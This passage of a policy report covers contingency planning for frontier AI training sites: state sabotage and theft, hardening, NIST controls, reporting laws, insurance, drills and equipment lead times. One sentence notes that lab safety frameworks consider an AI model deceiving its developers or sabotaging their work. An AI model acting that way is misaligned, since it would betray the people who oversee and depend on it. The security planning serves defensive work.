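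Theft may give some warning of sabotage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might watch an American lab approach superintelligence, steal what it needed to catch up, and only then begin to sabotage the lab's work in a deniable way. This scenario is hypothetical, but it suggests that a lab should look for tampering if it discovers, late in a training run, that a state has stolen from it.

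Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited attacks to warn a state that it has gone too far. But the warning would fail if engineers mistook covert sabotage for a faulty chip or a bad design. A government with intelligence about the rival's intentions may understand the situation better, so the lab needs a government contact who can pass on warnings quickly.

Public threats are unreliable signs of an attack. Iran named American technology companies as targets about a month after the first strikes on Amazon's sites. According to Clancy and Naugle, it then threatened the Stargate UAE data center but did not carry out the threat.

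### Hardening and dispersal

Stronger protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it may also alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily protected project could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They want states to leave their AI projects open to observation and sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States protects its sites, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

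The invented figures in the table show how both sides could be right. Suppose a bunker cuts a missile strike's chance of success from 60 to 30 percent. A strike is then never worthwhile, however worried the rival is, but covert sabotage still is. While the bunker is under construction, a strike still has a 60 percent chance of success. If the construction raises the rival's estimate of the danger from 30 to 60 percent, a strike becomes its best choice until the bunker is finished.

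Researchers at RAND favor resilience, the ability to keep working after damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. Mueller and Mazarr also worked on Rehman's critique of MAIM, so these proposals are not independent of it.

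Off-site copies and an agreement to use an alternate site provide some of this resilience, and a rival has less reason to find them threatening because companies make the same arrangements to prepare for fires. Spreading a training run across many sites reduces the damage from any one attack but also makes the project harder to watch, which could increase a rival's suspicion. A lab could reduce that suspicion by disclosing where its large sites are, if its government agrees.

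Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians. But this could also make a strike more tempting, because the attacker would expect less retaliation for destroying machines than for killing people. Operators of remote sites should also plan for repair crews and spare parts to take longer to arrive.

Barnett and Scher point out that any peace that depends on the threat of sabotage would require security at AI projects to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. That would be about SL3 on RAND's scale. A lab should not choose this level on its own to reassure a rival, because a state that can get in to look can also steal the weights or corrupt the training run. Governments that want rivals to see what a site is doing can negotiate inspections without weakening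 its defenses.

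## What standards, laws and company policies ask for

Labs and compute operators can take much of a contingency plan from published documents, but they have to assemble it themselves. General computer-security standards give the most detailed instructions for handling an outage, while AI-specific documents mainly cover theft, tampering and misuse.

### The general catalog of controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogs security measures, called controls, for computer systems. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* reproduces all 49 entries in the catalog's contingency planning family. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, sorts the controls into three baselines of increasing strictness.

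Class B, the least demanding, includes six of the 49 entries: a policy, a plan, training, tests, backups and a way to restore the system. Class C includes 23 and adds alternate storage and processing sites, far enough from the main site to reduce the risk that one disaster hits both. Class D includes 35 and adds a test at the alternate site and trial restorations from a sample of the backups. A lab that sells no cloud services to the government can still use the entries as a free checklist.

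Fourteen entries are in none of the baselines, and several of those are especially useful for a training run.

| Control outside all three baselines | Use at a training site |
|---|---|
| Coordinate the plan with the plans of outside providers | A lab that rents its site cannot restore power or cooling itself |
| Include a full recovery in the tests | Restarts often fail, as they did on Lablup's cluster |
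| Require two people to approve the deletion of backups | One intruder or insider could otherwise erase the last clean checkpoint |
| Prepare for being unable to return to the main site | Amazon's customers in the Gulf were still waiting after six months |
| Define a restricted "safe mode" and what triggers it | The run could continue with its outside connections cut |

Many controls leave blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to make backups. For the 90-day run described earlier, a lab might enter one off-site copy a day, a move to the alternate site within 28 days, and a trial restoration before the run starts. FedRAMP fills in some of the blanks for cloud providers, but it leaves the time allowed to restore a system to the provider's contract with its customer. A lab with a weak contract would therefore get little help from the standard.

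The catalog also requires an alternate site to have controls equivalent to those at the main site, so a lab could not move a run from an SL5 site to an SL3 site with free accelerators. It would have to upgrade the second site beforehand or accept a longer outage.

FedRAMP lets providers decide how far apart their sites should be based on the threats they face, and notes that distance matters less against a cyberattack. An intruder with an administrator's password can reach a distant backup as easily as a nearby one, so the off-site copies need their own administrators and passwords.

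A separate family of controls covers incident response. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Incident Response (IR)* (2025) lists its nine main controls, from training and testing to reporting. The one that comes closest to covering theft of weights is "information spillage response", which applies when sensitive data ends up on a system that should not hold it. Staff isolate that system and erase the data. This works if an engineer copies a checkpoint to the wrong server, but not if a thief has copied it to his own machine.

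In its commentary on the catalog, NIST treats incident response as part of contingency planning, which suits a training site better than the separate plans of Swanson and colleagues. NIST also notes that keeping a system running during an incident may conflict with having it shut down automatically. A lab has to decide which takes priority for each kind of alarm. It might let software stop the run on its own if the cooling pumps fail, but require a person's approval if one test score looks odd.

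### Drafts for AI data centers

NIST has begun to write guidance specifically for AI sites. On July 27, 2026, it published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and invited comments until September 25. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and lists the new threats, including model theft, poisoned data, malicious insiders and silent data corruption.

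Two of the threats they describe directly affect recovery. The first is malicious code in firmware, the low-level software built into a machine's components. This code can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new hard drive. If a lab only wipes its servers after tampering, it could load a clean checkpoint onto machines the intruder still controls, so it also has to verify the firmware or replace the parts. The second threat is data left in an accelerator's memory, which the next customer may be able to read. A lab that borrows an alternate site should therefore clear every chip's memory before handing the site back.

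For outages, the draft recommends spare hardware, monitoring and checkpoints. It also describes "dynamic replay", in which the healthy machines repeat only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed. Guo and Tomlinson justify these measures by the time and money saved. All of the measures are designed for a site that still mostly works, and none of the draft's six groups of recommendations deals with the loss of a building. NIST is covering power, cooling, buildings and staff in a separate effort.

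The draft is voluntary for private companies, but its contents may become binding through government contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that this happened with earlier NIST publications, including the 800-53 catalog, and that the draft places more obligations on data center operators than on the labs and other customers who use the sites. If the final version does the same, a lab could find it easier to demand certain protections from its operator, though the operator will probably charge for them.

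The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed older standards, including the 800-53 catalog and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and considers them sound for the environments they were designed for. It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding whatever AI training requires. One addition would be an agreed vocabulary for AI incidents, because an operator might otherwise log "unusual storage activity" while the lab searches the same records for "checkpoint manipulation". The foundation also wants response plans to allow for long recoveries and for intruders who stay hidden for a long time. It requests special response procedures for theft and two forms of tampering, but not for the loss of a site, which older standards already cover.

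The draft SL5 Standard follows the same approach. Thiergart and colleagues present it as an addition to the 800-53 catalog. Its ten families of controls include access, personnel, supply chains and physical protection, but not contingency planning or incident response. A version updated in June 2026 still has ten families, with 43 controls in total. An SL5 site probably still needs a recovery plan, because the draft lists availability among its security objectives and states that most controls from existing high-security baselines are necessary too. Thiergart and colleagues chose to begin with measures that take years to prepare.

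Because of the omission, each lab must decide how to reconcile the catalog's regular off-site backups with the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data. A worked example in a future version of the standard could help.

More standards and guidance are in development. The program of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a government framework for AI data center security. Two of the talk titles mention resilience, but none mentions backups or recovery. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) presented possible changes to NIST's incident-response guide, which the agency last revised in 2025. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile already recommends AI-specific procedures for containing an incident, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for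 Artificial Intelligence*.

### Who must report an incident, and how fast

Five sets of rules could require a lab or its operator to report an incident at a training site. They differ in who has to report and what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most advanced models, if they have signed | Serious incidents involving a model, including theft of its weights | European Commission and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for theft of weights |
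| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud and data center companies, among others | Significant incidents, including outages | National authority or cyber response team | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report a month later |
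| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Companies in critical sectors | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. NIS2 applies through each EU country's own laws. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule is in force. The EU Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models was due to begin on August 2, 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta refused.

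Under California's SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, counts as a critical safety incident that must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). If a foreign state stole a checkpoint on day 60 of a run, the lab would not have to report the theft to California, even if the finished model could help attackers break into power plants. The theft would become reportable if someone later used the stolen model to kill, but by then it would be too late for officials to help contain it. SB 53 covers prevention more broadly, requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

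The EU Code has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks and the theft of model weights among the serious incidents that developers must report, even if no one has been hurt. The Code also covers a model's development before release. Developers could therefore have to report a theft under the Code but not under California law.

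An outage at a training site would rarely have to be reported under the AI rules. The EU Code sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this applies when the model causes the disruption. The deadline does not cover a fire that destroys the data center where the model is training.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to accidents as well as attacks, and requires the companies it covers to prepare backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. But its category of data center services excludes a data center that a company owns and runs only for itself. A lab that rents its site may therefore benefit from duties that would not apply if it trained in its own data center.

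A lab cannot wait until it understands an incident to report it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the first report under the Code should state what the company knows and what information is missing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A lab could prepare a one-page form with space for the time of discovery, the affected systems and any sign of an attack, which would be enough to begin a report under any of the five rules.

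The final report has to include the root cause, so the lab must preserve its records from the start. The Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, warns that this information is often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone notices an incident. Training sites are especially prone to this because of their automatic recovery software. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a lab's lawyers less reluctant to report early.

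Other labs will learn little from the reports filed in California. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and companies may remove trade secrets from the versions legislators see. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary. Mayer Brown describes it as anonymized and aggregated, so it may show how many incidents occurred but probably not how an intruder got in.

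### What the companies have promised

The largest AI labs have published frameworks for how they will manage severe dangers from their models. Labs revise these documents often, so planners should check the latest versions before relying on a particular promise.

AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on theft. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties the protection of model weights to RAND's security levels, with stronger protection for more dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to protect its more capable models from theft by most attackers and to document how it would meet that standard on a partner's premises. The documentation requirement would also be useful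 for an alternate site, which will often belong to someone else.

The frameworks give less attention to tampering than to theft. Restricted access and code review protect a model from both, but the frameworks give theft as the main reason for them. When the companies write about sabotage, they usually mean that the AI model itself might deceive its developers or damage their work. A lab can use some of the same defenses against a human saboteur, including independent review of changes to the training code, but it would still need its own procedure for finding a checkpoint that has not been tampered with.

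None of these versions sets a recovery time objective (RTO) for a training site or requires an off-site checkpoint. This is understandable, because the frameworks are about harm to the public, and losing a model in a fire doesn't cause any. The companies may still have recovery plans that they treat as ordinary business and keep private.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised internal procedures for pausing training if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, and for responding to a security incident involving weights. A lab should also have a procedure for stopping a run because of suspected tampering. The harder part is deciding when to restart. A two-week stop on 100,000 accelerators costs $67 million, and pressure to resume will grow each day. Managers should therefore set the restart conditions before the run begins. They might require that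 investigators have closed the intruder's route, that a separate team has verified the checkpoint, and that a named executive who does not run the project has approved the restart.

The lab can restart in stages. It can begin with the small cluster that checks old training steps, which helps the investigation, then run short experiments that have no outside connections. The main run should come last. If the model being trained can act on its own, for example by running programs, the lab can limit those abilities first. Inside Privacy notes that NIST's draft profile recommends defining in advance the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy.

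### Contracts and insurance

A lab that rents its site depends on its contract with the operator for most of its protection against outages. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared sites, in which customers want privacy, model owners want protection from theft and sabotage, and the operator wants protection from malicious customers. Farmer and Abutouq, two lawyers who summarized the draft Cyber AI Profile, report that it recommends AI-specific contract terms and including key suppliers in incident planning.

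The 800-53 catalog suggests that an agreement for an alternate site state whose work has priority if several customers need it. Its strictest baseline has customers review their telecommunications provider's contingency plan and obtain evidence that the provider has tested it. A lab could ask the same of a compute operator. It could also require the operator to disclose the suspected cause of any outage within a few hours, rather than the 36 hours Amazon took in the Gulf.

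The payment terms may matter more than any of these promises, because they determine whether the operator gains from being prepared. In the earlier example, a $5 million spare part would cut an outage from 180 days to 14. Suppose the lab pays $4.8 million a day in rent.

| Rent during an outage | What the spare saves the operator | Operator should buy it if the chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|
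| Stops until the site reopens | $797 million | 1 in 160 |
| Stops for at most 30 days | $77 million | 1 in 15 |
| Continues | Nothing | No chance is high enough |

In the second case, the operator loses 14 days of rent with the spare and 30 days without it. If the chance of needing the spare is 1 in 100, buying it is clearly worthwhile for the two companies together, but not for the operator alone. The lab can solve this by paying for the spare and requiring in the contract that the operator keep it nearby. Operators can reasonably resist contracts that put no limit on lost rent, since a long outage could bankrupt them and leave nobody to repair the site.

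Insurance can repay some of a lab's financial losses but not the lost time. Property insurance generally covers fire damage to the machines, and business-interruption insurance covers the income lost afterwards. An unfinished model earns no income, so a lab may struggle to prove its loss unless the policy sets a value for each day of interrupted training.

Attacks by states are harder to insure, so a lab should not count on insurance to pay for its recovery. Property policies usually exclude war. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London has also required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that severely impair a country's ability to function. Quiet sabotage of one lab would probably not reach that threshold, but the insurer could still dispute the claim. The drug company Merck suffered heavy losses in June 2017 from NotPetya, malware that several governments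 attributed to Russia. Its insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions. An American court ruled in Merck's favor in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

### Exercises

Published exercises have mostly tested how people share information. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other government agencies, and used them to write a guide to reporting and cooperation. Such discussions can show that nobody knows whom to call, but they don't test whether a checkpoint will load.

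No lab appears to have publicly described a full rehearsal in which it treated its main site as destroyed and resumed a frontier training run elsewhere. The closest published test of equipment is Meta's shutdown of one replica, which tested the loss of a small part of a working system. Labs may have held full rehearsals privately, and they have good reason not to publish any weaknesses they found.

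A lab can run a useful recovery rehearsal for $12,000, the cost of six hours on 1,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. A 14-terabyte checkpoint divided among them takes up 14 gigabytes on each, which fits easily in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an NVIDIA H100. The team could retrieve the off-site copy, decrypt it without help from the main site, and repeat a few training steps to compare the results. This would reveal a missing key or an incomplete backup, but not whether 100,000 accelerators could work together at the alternate site. The lab should therefore also run a short full-scale test if the site's owner will allow it. Six hours at that scale would cost $1.2 million.

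The 800-53 catalog also includes exercises in which the organization deliberately disrupts its own system. A lab could cut a live run's outside connections for an hour to see whether the staff on site can manage alone. To test how well it detects tampering, a small team could secretly alter the training code of a minor experiment and measure how long the engineers take to notice. Both tests need a senior manager's approval and a quick way to end them.

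### Is theft better covered than outage or sabotage?

Documents written specifically for AI cover theft better than outages. The company frameworks, the SL5 draft and the EU Code all explicitly call for protecting weights, but none has detailed rules for the loss of a training site. Older and more general rules give more attention to outages. The 800-53 catalog has 49 entries on contingency planning, while its closest match for the theft of weights is a procedure for misplaced files. NIS2 requires disaster recovery, and its deadlines for reporting outages are shorter than the EU Code's deadlines for reporting theft. A lab that read only the AI documents would therefore underestimate how much guidance exists on outages.

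There is also a good argument that outages need fewer rules, since rules are more useful when the company that could prevent a harm would not suffer most of it. Idle accelerators cost a lab so much that it already has a strong reason to keep them running, and large training runs have become much more reliable without any law requiring it. If someone steals a dangerous model, however, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company, while the lab still has its own copy.

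The argument is strongest for small, frequent failures, because engineers see their effects every day. It is weaker for the loss of a whole site, which a manager may never experience. Yandex's customers had good reason to back up their data, but some had no copy when the drones attacked. Contracts can also leave the operator with little to gain from preparing, as in the example of the spare part. And several labs may be counting on the same alternate site. If the agreements are secret, no lab can discover this by itself, so an operator or a regulator would have to compare them.

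Existing standards, laws and company policies cover sabotage of a training run least well. They offer many ways to keep intruders out and some ways to check data and hardware, but little guidance on choosing a clean checkpoint or deciding when to restart. Commercial incentives to prevent sabotage are also less reliable, because a lab that mistakes sabotage for a weak design never learns that it had a reason to pay for protection.

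## How early to start: lead times and a worked schedule

Some measures in a contingency plan take an afternoon to arrange, while others take far longer than the training run they protect. For each one, planners can work backwards from the day they need it:

latest start = date of need − lead time − margin for error

A lab usually needs equipment on site well before the first day of training, because staff have to install and test it. Suppose a lab needs a large power transformer nine months before a training run. If delivery takes 30 months and the lab allows six months for delays, it has to place the order 45 months before the run.

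Published lead times are often averages, and a buyer who plans for the average will be late roughly half the time. The right margin depends on what it costs to be early or late. Ordering a day sooner costs *h*, mostly interest, if the item would have arrived in time anyway. It saves *p*, the cost of a day's delay, if the item would have been late. The lab should keep moving the order earlier until the chance of being late falls to

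*h*/(*h* + *p*)

A $10 million transformer financed at 10 percent a year costs about $2,700 a day to own. Even if a day's delay costs only $480,000, a tenth of the daily cost of 100,000 accelerators, the lab should accept no more than a 0.6 percent chance of being late. It should therefore plan around the longest lead time suppliers think credible. Accelerators are different because they cost far more and lose value quickly as newer chips appear.

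### Electrical equipment and buildings

Ghosh and colleagues list approximate lead times for the electrical equipment of a new AI data center.

| Item | Lead time in months |
|---|---|
| Medium-voltage breakers, which cut off the current after a fault | 4–6 |
| Battery system | 9–15 |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 |
| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 |
| Main transformers | 36–52 |
| Grid connection | 48–60 |

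Estimates of transformer lead times vary widely. POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025 that found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, and 144 weeks for transformers that connect power plants to the grid. PwC analysts put the wait for the largest units at up to four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* puts it at more than three years for large units. These figures are compatible, since an average of 29 months can include much longer waits. A big training site needs transformers at the large end of the range.

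Some brokers told POWER magazine that there is no real shortage and that buyers cause their own delays through poor purchasing. Brokers have a commercial interest in this claim, but a buyer who accepts a refurbished unit may avoid part of the wait. pv magazine reports that some companies already use refurbished equipment until their new units arrive.

Demand is still rising. In October 2026, the supplier Hubbell said that data centers' purchases of electrical equipment had grown 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). New factories will take time to help. Hitachi Energy's new American plant is due to open in 2028.

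Buyers have responded by ordering before they know exactly what they will build, and some pay extra for a place in a factory's production schedule before they have settled on a site. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. The maker, GE Vernova, is reportedly sold out beyond 2030 (rebuilding.tech, *Establishing Special Compute Zones*).

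Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of six 38 MW turbines and 20 gas engines that together supply 340 MW. That would suit a 300 MW site, because 302 MW would remain if one turbine failed. Ghosh and colleagues also prefer open-air breakers to metal-enclosed switchgear, which takes longer to get.

They propose building in phases, so that a site can open on its own gas power after about 24 months, install its main transformer by month 36 and connect to the grid between months 48 and 60. The month 36 target looks optimistic, because by their own figures the transformer might not arrive until month 52. Construction is less of an obstacle, since Global Data Center Hub estimates that it takes about two years. A site that waits for the grid could therefore have a finished hall standing empty for another two or three years.

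### Secure rooms, chips and staff

A lab can sometimes pay to get a transformer sooner, but money helps much less if the lab discovers that its building, chips or staff cannot meet the security level it needs.

Thiergart and colleagues base the building rules in the draft SL5 Standard on ICD 705, the US government's requirements for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes and cables. Radio shielding must contain the faint signals that computers give off, which an eavesdropper could use to recover data. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need enclosures that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

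A lab would struggle to add all this to a working data hall, where thick cooling pipes and power cables already run through the walls. IAPS consulted 21 experts and concluded that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. It also warns that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

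Chips take even longer to change. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the server around them from reading their memory, encrypt the data passing between chips and prove which software they are running. These features take years to develop, and a chipmaker has to include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection. A lab therefore has to request the features long before it orders chips for a particular site, preferably together with other labs so that the chipmaker has a reason to listen. If it is too late for that, the lab could allow only programs it has checked for ways to leak data, which Thiergart and colleagues consider promising but potentially complex.

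Staff vetting is the least certain of these lead times. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. All employees fill in a detailed disclosure form modeled on the government's own, and for the top two levels the lab also interviews them and people who know them. Only staff at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Keeping two there takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten employees, allowing for holidays and illness. Every repair technician also needs the same vetting or an escort.

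Thiergart considers the American government's clearance process too slow for AI labs, many of whose engineers are not US citizens. Private vetting should be quicker, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that it can keep out agents of the most capable states. A lab that needs government help with vetting may also need a new contract or even a change in the law, which could take longer than the checks. Vetting everyone years ahead is wasteful because the draft requires new checks on the most trusted staff every 13 months.

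### The argument for starting now

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and argue that this "requires starting now". Their aim is for labs to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not for every lab to operate at SL5 immediately. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a slightly more ambitious target of three to six months.

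Six months would be enough to move a model, change access rights and cut network connections, but not to build a shielded hall. For comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could phase in over six to 12 months, and SL3 is meant to stop only criminal groups and insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to two people cited in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Reuters could not verify the claim.

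The equipment figures support the timetable. If a lab starts designing a new building in January 2027 and takes nine months to design it and two years to build it, it will finish in October 2029. That leaves three months of the target period for everything else, provided power is available. To reach SL5 in 2028, the lab would have to use a building that already exists or is well under way.

The call to start immediately deserves some caution because it comes from a group founded to promote SL5. RAND had already called in 2024 for investments "starting today", and in May 2025 Thiergart said the work was probably about three years late. The buildings and chips would take years no matter who asked for them, but the argument for haste is weaker for rules and procedures, which a lab can write later.

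*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a government program lasting two to three years. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study of model security, writes that the United States would be "years away" from protecting its AI systems if national security depended on it tomorrow. The government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and which existing sites could be converted. It would then build small pilot sites, and finally full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. Intelligence agencies would test important AI systems every quarter with real attack methods, including break-ins and previously unknown software flaws.

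The economic case for government funding is that much of the harm would fall outside the company, and a company that pays for protection may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore proposes that the government develop the tools without yet requiring labs to use them.

The pilot sites would run finished models but not train them. A lab could use them in an emergency to house a model that it found, after training, would be dangerous if stolen. Moving the model would be too late if a thief had already copied the weights during training, so the lab would still have to secure its own training site.

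### The argument for waiting

Early preparation can be a poor investment, and in a race it can do harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A security program that slowed the leader by six months could use up the whole lead. If the rival were less careful, the public would be no safer. Thiergart, who strongly favors SL5, accepts that separating information as strictly as secret government programs usually do would reduce a lab's productivity too much.

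A site planned years ahead may also be obsolete when it opens. Ghosh and colleagues note that racks used to draw 7 to 20 kilowatts and can now exceed 100. Help Net Security adds that older data centers cannot run such equipment without rebuilding. The whole site may also be too small. Ghosh and colleagues cite projections that a single frontier training run may need 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030. A 300 MW site that opened that year would have 2 to 8 percent of the necessary power, and all the effort spent on protecting frontier training there would have gone into a site too small for it.

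The forecasts behind the security measures are no more certain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but think it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development or create severe risks. A lab could spend heavily on SL5 and never train a model that needed it. Ghosh and colleagues expect work on the new grid standards to continue beyond 2027, so the lab may also need to change its power equipment.

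Early orders can also harm others. Ghosh and colleagues blame speculative projects for congesting the queue for grid connections. If every lab also reserved transformers it might never use, utilities would wait longer to replace their old ones.

Finally, a written plan goes out of date. If 15 percent of the people named in it change jobs each year, only 44 percent are still in place after five years. Managers may feel protected by an outdated plan and stop looking for new dangers, in which case it does more harm than having no plan.

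### What to decide early and what to leave

These objections are strongest against buying everything early and much weaker against cheap decisions that keep a later purchase possible. Fist and colleagues argue that a government policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk proves unlikely. A lab can use a similar test for decisions about a building.

| Cheap early choice | Expensive step that can wait |
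|---|---|
| Buy land with room for a second substation | Build the substation |
| Reserve a transformer production slot that the lab can resell | Pay for the transformer |
| Leave space and floor strength for shielded racks | Buy the racks |
| Tell the chipmaker which security features the lab will want | Order 100,000 chips |
| Vet a small core team | Vet everyone who will have access |

Suppose that preparing a hall for shielding costs $10 million during construction, and installing the shielding later costs another $90 million. Without the preparation, fitting the same shielding would cost $300 million. If *q* is the chance that the lab will need it, preparing is the better choice when

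10 + 90*q* < 300*q*

that is, when *q* is above about 5 percent. Installing everything at once for $100 million is cheaper only if the price would rise later. A lab might still choose it if the need could arise too suddenly for the work to finish in time. These prices are invented, but a lab could get real ones from its builder before it settles the design.

This approach also addresses much of the worry about falling behind in the race, because reserving a slot or strengthening a floor needn't delay a training run. Where a measure would cause a delay, managers should count that among its drawbacks. A two-month delay would use up a quarter to a half of a four-to-eight-month lead. The lab can also guard against obsolescence by committing early to things that age slowly, such as land and power lines, and late to racks and chips.

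For measures that do cost a lot, a simple calculation gives the point at which they pay. If a measure costs $20 million and would save a $500 million run, it is worth buying when it averts more than a 4 percent chance of loss:

$20 million ÷ $500 million = 0.04

A measure's value depends on how much it reduces the risk. Cutting the chance of loss from 6 percent to 1 percent is worth $25 million, so the measure pays. If the initial chance was only 3 percent, even perfect protection is worth no more than $15 million.

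The threshold depends on when the lab pays and how many runs the measure protects. If the lab has to pay four years before the run and could otherwise earn 10 percent a year on the money, the $20 million cost is equivalent to $29 million at the time of the run, and the threshold rises to almost 6 percent. If the same measure protects four such runs, the threshold falls to about 1.5 percent per run.

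Cheap measures also reduce the value of expensive ones. Once a lab sends an off-site copy every day, a fire destroys about $5 million of computing instead of the whole run. A $20 million fire barrier can then no longer pay for itself through saved computing, although it might by preventing months of delay. The lab should arrange the copies first and then recalculate. Copies do nothing against theft, so they don't change the threshold for measures that keep thieves out.

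### A schedule for a 300 MW site

This schedule is for a hypothetical lab that wants to rent a new 300 MW site, about the size of the OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, which draws 295 MW. The lab needs the building and its power supply six months before training begins, to leave time for installation and tests. The site will open on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. The schedule uses the longest lead times in Ghosh and colleagues' table plus a six-month margin, and assumes nine months for design and a year, including a margin, for vetting staff.

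| Months before training | Step | Hard to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Siting: choose the land, apply for a grid connection, reserve transformers and high-voltage breakers | Exposure to floods and weapons, grid region, distance from repair crews |
| 36 | Design: settle the layout, sign the lease, start construction | Shielding, routes of pipes and cables, space between batteries and chips |
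| 36 to 18 | Procurement: order turbines by month 36, batteries by month 27, medium-voltage breakers and chips by month 18; begin vetting staff | Makers of the equipment, security features of the chips |
| 12 | Contracts: agree on an alternate site, repairs and insurance | Priority at the alternate site, who pays for an outage |
| 3 | Restore tests: load an off-site checkpoint from a trial run | Checkpoint format, encryption method, location of the keys |
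| 2 | Exercises: rehearse a power cut, a theft and suspected tampering | Roles and stopping rules, unless staff rehearse again |
| ½ | Final go-ahead | Starting records of the code, data and machines |

A lab that chose its land in January 2027 could begin training in October 2030. The grid connection would follow 3 to 15 months later. Connecting to the grid involves electrical tests that could stop a run, so the operator should do it between runs. If the lab insisted on grid power from the first day, it would have to apply 72 months ahead, which would move the start of training to January 2033.

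WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends checking at this stage whether the land is near a military installation or port where the American government reviews foreign investment. The lab should also find out who else is investing, because turning down an investor is far easier than removing one when the site is half-built.

**Design and procurement.** The lab has the most influence over the operator before signing the lease, so it should settle by then who controls the cooling software, how quickly the operator must report a fault and where spare parts will be stored. Once construction starts, each change costs more and may delay the opening.

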